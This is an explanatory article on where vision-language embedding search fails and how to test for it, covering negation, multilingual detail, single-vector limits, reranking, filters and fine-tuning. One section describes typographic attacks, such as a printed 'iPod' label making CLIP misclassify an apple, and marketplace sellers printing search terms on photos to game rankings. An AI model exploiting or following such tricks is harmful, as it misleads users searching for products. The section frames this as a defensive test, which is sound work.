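The query "a car but no traffic light" ranks the photos correctly only if its number for traffic lights is negative. But in training, the photos that match this query contain no traffic light, so their number for traffic lights is 0. Multiplying by 0 gives the same score whatever the query's number is, so the matching pairs never push the query's number below zero. At best, the model learns to ignore the traffic light.

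The proof assumes that every concept has its own direction in the space and that photos never have negative values. It also covers only the part of training that pulls matching pairs together. Kim and colleagues argue separately that training on deliberately chosen mismatches doesn't solve the problem either. Real models don't fit these assumptions neatly, which is a reason to test Clipstral instead of assuming it will fail.

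Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that retrieval scores can't reliably show whether a model understands negation. One reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a typical photo collection has few pictures with both a car and a traffic light, so a model asked for a car without a traffic light can ignore the second half of the query and still do well. A test using "a beach with no people", a query from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), therefore needs a collection with plenty of crowded beaches.

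A workaround from Kim and colleagues uses the existing image vectors to score each photo for the wanted object and subtract a penalty if the unwanted object is also present. On a benchmark where every search included photos with both objects, this raised CLIP's mean average precision from 63.2 to 82.8. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when right photos rank above wrong ones. The system must first recognize that a query excludes something, which is easy for "no people" and harder for "an otherwise empty beach".

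### Text that misleads the model

Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, so contrastive training rewards a model for reading them. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label marked "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Mistral's model card excludes images with a lot of text, but a single printed word can turn up in any warehouse or street photo. You can test whether such a word affects the results by pasting the wrong word onto 30 photos and comparing their ranks before and after. A nonsense word of the same size is a good control, because covering part of the picture can also change the score. If the wrong word changes the ranks more than the nonsense word does, sellers on a marketplace could exploit this by printing popular search terms on their product photos.

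### Fine distinctions in other languages

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested whether models can match details in 14 languages. It used 953 pairs of photos, each with an original and a copy in which an image generator had changed one object, for instance turning an elephant into a giraffe. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models passed under the same strict rule as in *CompoSET*, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

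| Model | English | German | Hindi | Japanese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 70.5 | 70.5 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 42.7 |
| MEXMA-SigLIP 2 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B (generative) | 72.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 50.4 |

Scores are far higher than in *CompoSET*, probably in part because telling an elephant from a giraffe is easier than spotting a swapped colour or count. But SigLIP 2 scores 19 points lower in Japanese than in English, even though Japanese has plenty of text online. MEXMA-SigLIP 2 pairs a SigLIP image encoder with a different text encoder and has no such drop, which suggests that the weakness is mostly in SigLIP 2's text encoder. That is mildly encouraging for Clipstral, which has a large multilingual text encoder. Clipstral's average over 36 languages in Mistral's tests doesn't show whether it avoids the drop, because those tests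 don't use pairs that differ in one detail.

Across all 12 models, the amount of text on the web in a language was the best predictor of that language's score. One large web collection has 29 gigabytes of text in Azerbaijani and 6,400 in Russian.

Manea and colleagues also gave models a correct caption in one language and a wrong one in English. On average, the models were biased towards English, dual encoders less so than generative models. An index that mixes descriptions in several languages could therefore favour the English ones. The test photos mostly show North American scenes, so a good score in Hindi is weak evidence that a model will work well on photos from India.

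### What a single vector cannot retrieve

Some searches fail because one vector of fixed length can't express them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how many different result lists an index can produce. Suppose a collection has *n* items and users may want any group of *k* of them. Every item in the group has to score at least 2*γ* higher than every item outside it. Then the vectors need at least this many numbers:

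*d* ≥ log(number of possible groups) / log(1 + 1/*γ*)

This is because each group needs its own query vector, any two of these vectors must be at least 2*γ* apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere.

For a million items, groups of two and a score gap of 0.2, the minimum is 12 numbers per embedding. For groups of 1,000 it is 3,296, more than three times Clipstral's 1,024. A gap of 0.02 would be more realistic for many photo searches, but the same formula still gives a minimum of about 1,700. So there are groups of 1,000 photos that no query could retrieve exactly with that gap, though most of them are arbitrary collections that nobody would ask for.

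The formula gives a minimum, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also had a computer adjust the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent images or language, until every pair of items had a query that returned it. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that vectors of 1,024 numbers are enough for all pairs among about 4 million items.

Real models fail well before they reach the theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues built a benchmark called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of what people like, with questions such as "who likes apples?" that each have two right answers. Leading text embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles in their first 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 profiles, although 12 numbers per vector are enough for it in principle. The theoretical limit can't explain that failure. The models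 probably haven't learned to keep dozens of unrelated facts separate in one vector.

LIMIT contains only text, but a photo of a supermarket shelf poses a similar problem. You can test Clipstral on photos that each show 20 or more different objects, searching first for single objects and then for pairs that appear together in only one or two photos. If only the single-object searches work, splitting the photos into tiles or using a model that produces many vectors per image may give better results.

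### Reranking the top results

Hugging Face lists four ready-made rerankers that accept images, two from Qwen and one each from NVIDIA and Jina AI. Only the Qwen models also accept video.

Recall at 10 (R@10) shows in advance how much a reranker could help. If R@1 is 80% and R@10 is 93%, a perfect reranker of the first ten results would raise R@1 to 93%. If R@10 is 82%, the reranker could add only two points, and the operator would have to rerank a longer list or improve the first search to gain more.

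A model that processes the query and the item together can avoid the single-vector limit. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right profiles in its first two results.

It is less certain that a reranker would help with fine visual detail. In English, Qwen 3 VL 8B scored only 1.8 points higher than SigLIP 2 So400m on *MultiInpaintCOCO*, which is within the margin of error. Qwen's test was harder, because Manea and colleagues required it to give the same answer after they swapped the order of the options. In Japanese, Qwen scored 17.5 points higher. Qwen is a general-purpose model, so a reranker needs to be tested separately for the same weaknesses.

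### Filters on metadata

Filtering search results is often more reliable than using a better model. You can store dates, places, product colours and counts in a database next to the vectors. If a person detector has processed every photo, you can also filter for photos with no people.

The software should apply the filter before it picks the top results. If only 1% of photos meet the condition, the first 100 results of an unfiltered search will include about one match on average. A filter also repeats any mistakes in the data it uses. If the detector misses a swimmer far out at sea, the filter will treat the photo as an empty beach.

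### Fine-tuning

Customers can adapt Clipstral through Mistral Forge, according to oaoage. Because the weights are public, companies can also fine-tune the model themselves. Hugging Face has a guide for multimodal embedding models.

Training that targets a weakness can reduce it. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on a test of word order and 5.8% on a test of which object has which attribute.

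But fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Kim and colleagues compared CLIP with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on negated captions. The fine-tuned version did better on negated queries in the car-and-traffic-light style, with a mean average precision of 68.8 against CLIP's 63.2, but worse on ordinary photo searches, where recall at 5 fell from 65.3% to 54.9%. According to *SpaceVLM* (2025), such training doesn't fully close the gap between ordinary and negated queries, and often makes models worse at unrelated tasks.

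Fine-tuning can also make almost no difference. When Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model on examples similar to LIMIT, its recall at 10 rose from nearly zero to 2.8%.

Fine-tuning is most promising when the failures come from unfamiliar words or objects, such as a company's names for its own machine parts. If the query "type 4 bracket" fails because the term wasn't in the model's training data, fine-tuning on a few thousand captioned photos may fix the problem. If fine-tuning changes the image encoder, the operator has to embed the whole collection again. Training only the text encoder avoids this, because the stored photo vectors stay valid, but it can't recover visual details that the image encoder doesn't capture.

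The acceptance test's queries and photos must stay out of the training data. After fine-tuning, the operator should rerun both the ordinary queries and the ones the training was meant to fix, then compare the old and new versions query by query with the paired test.
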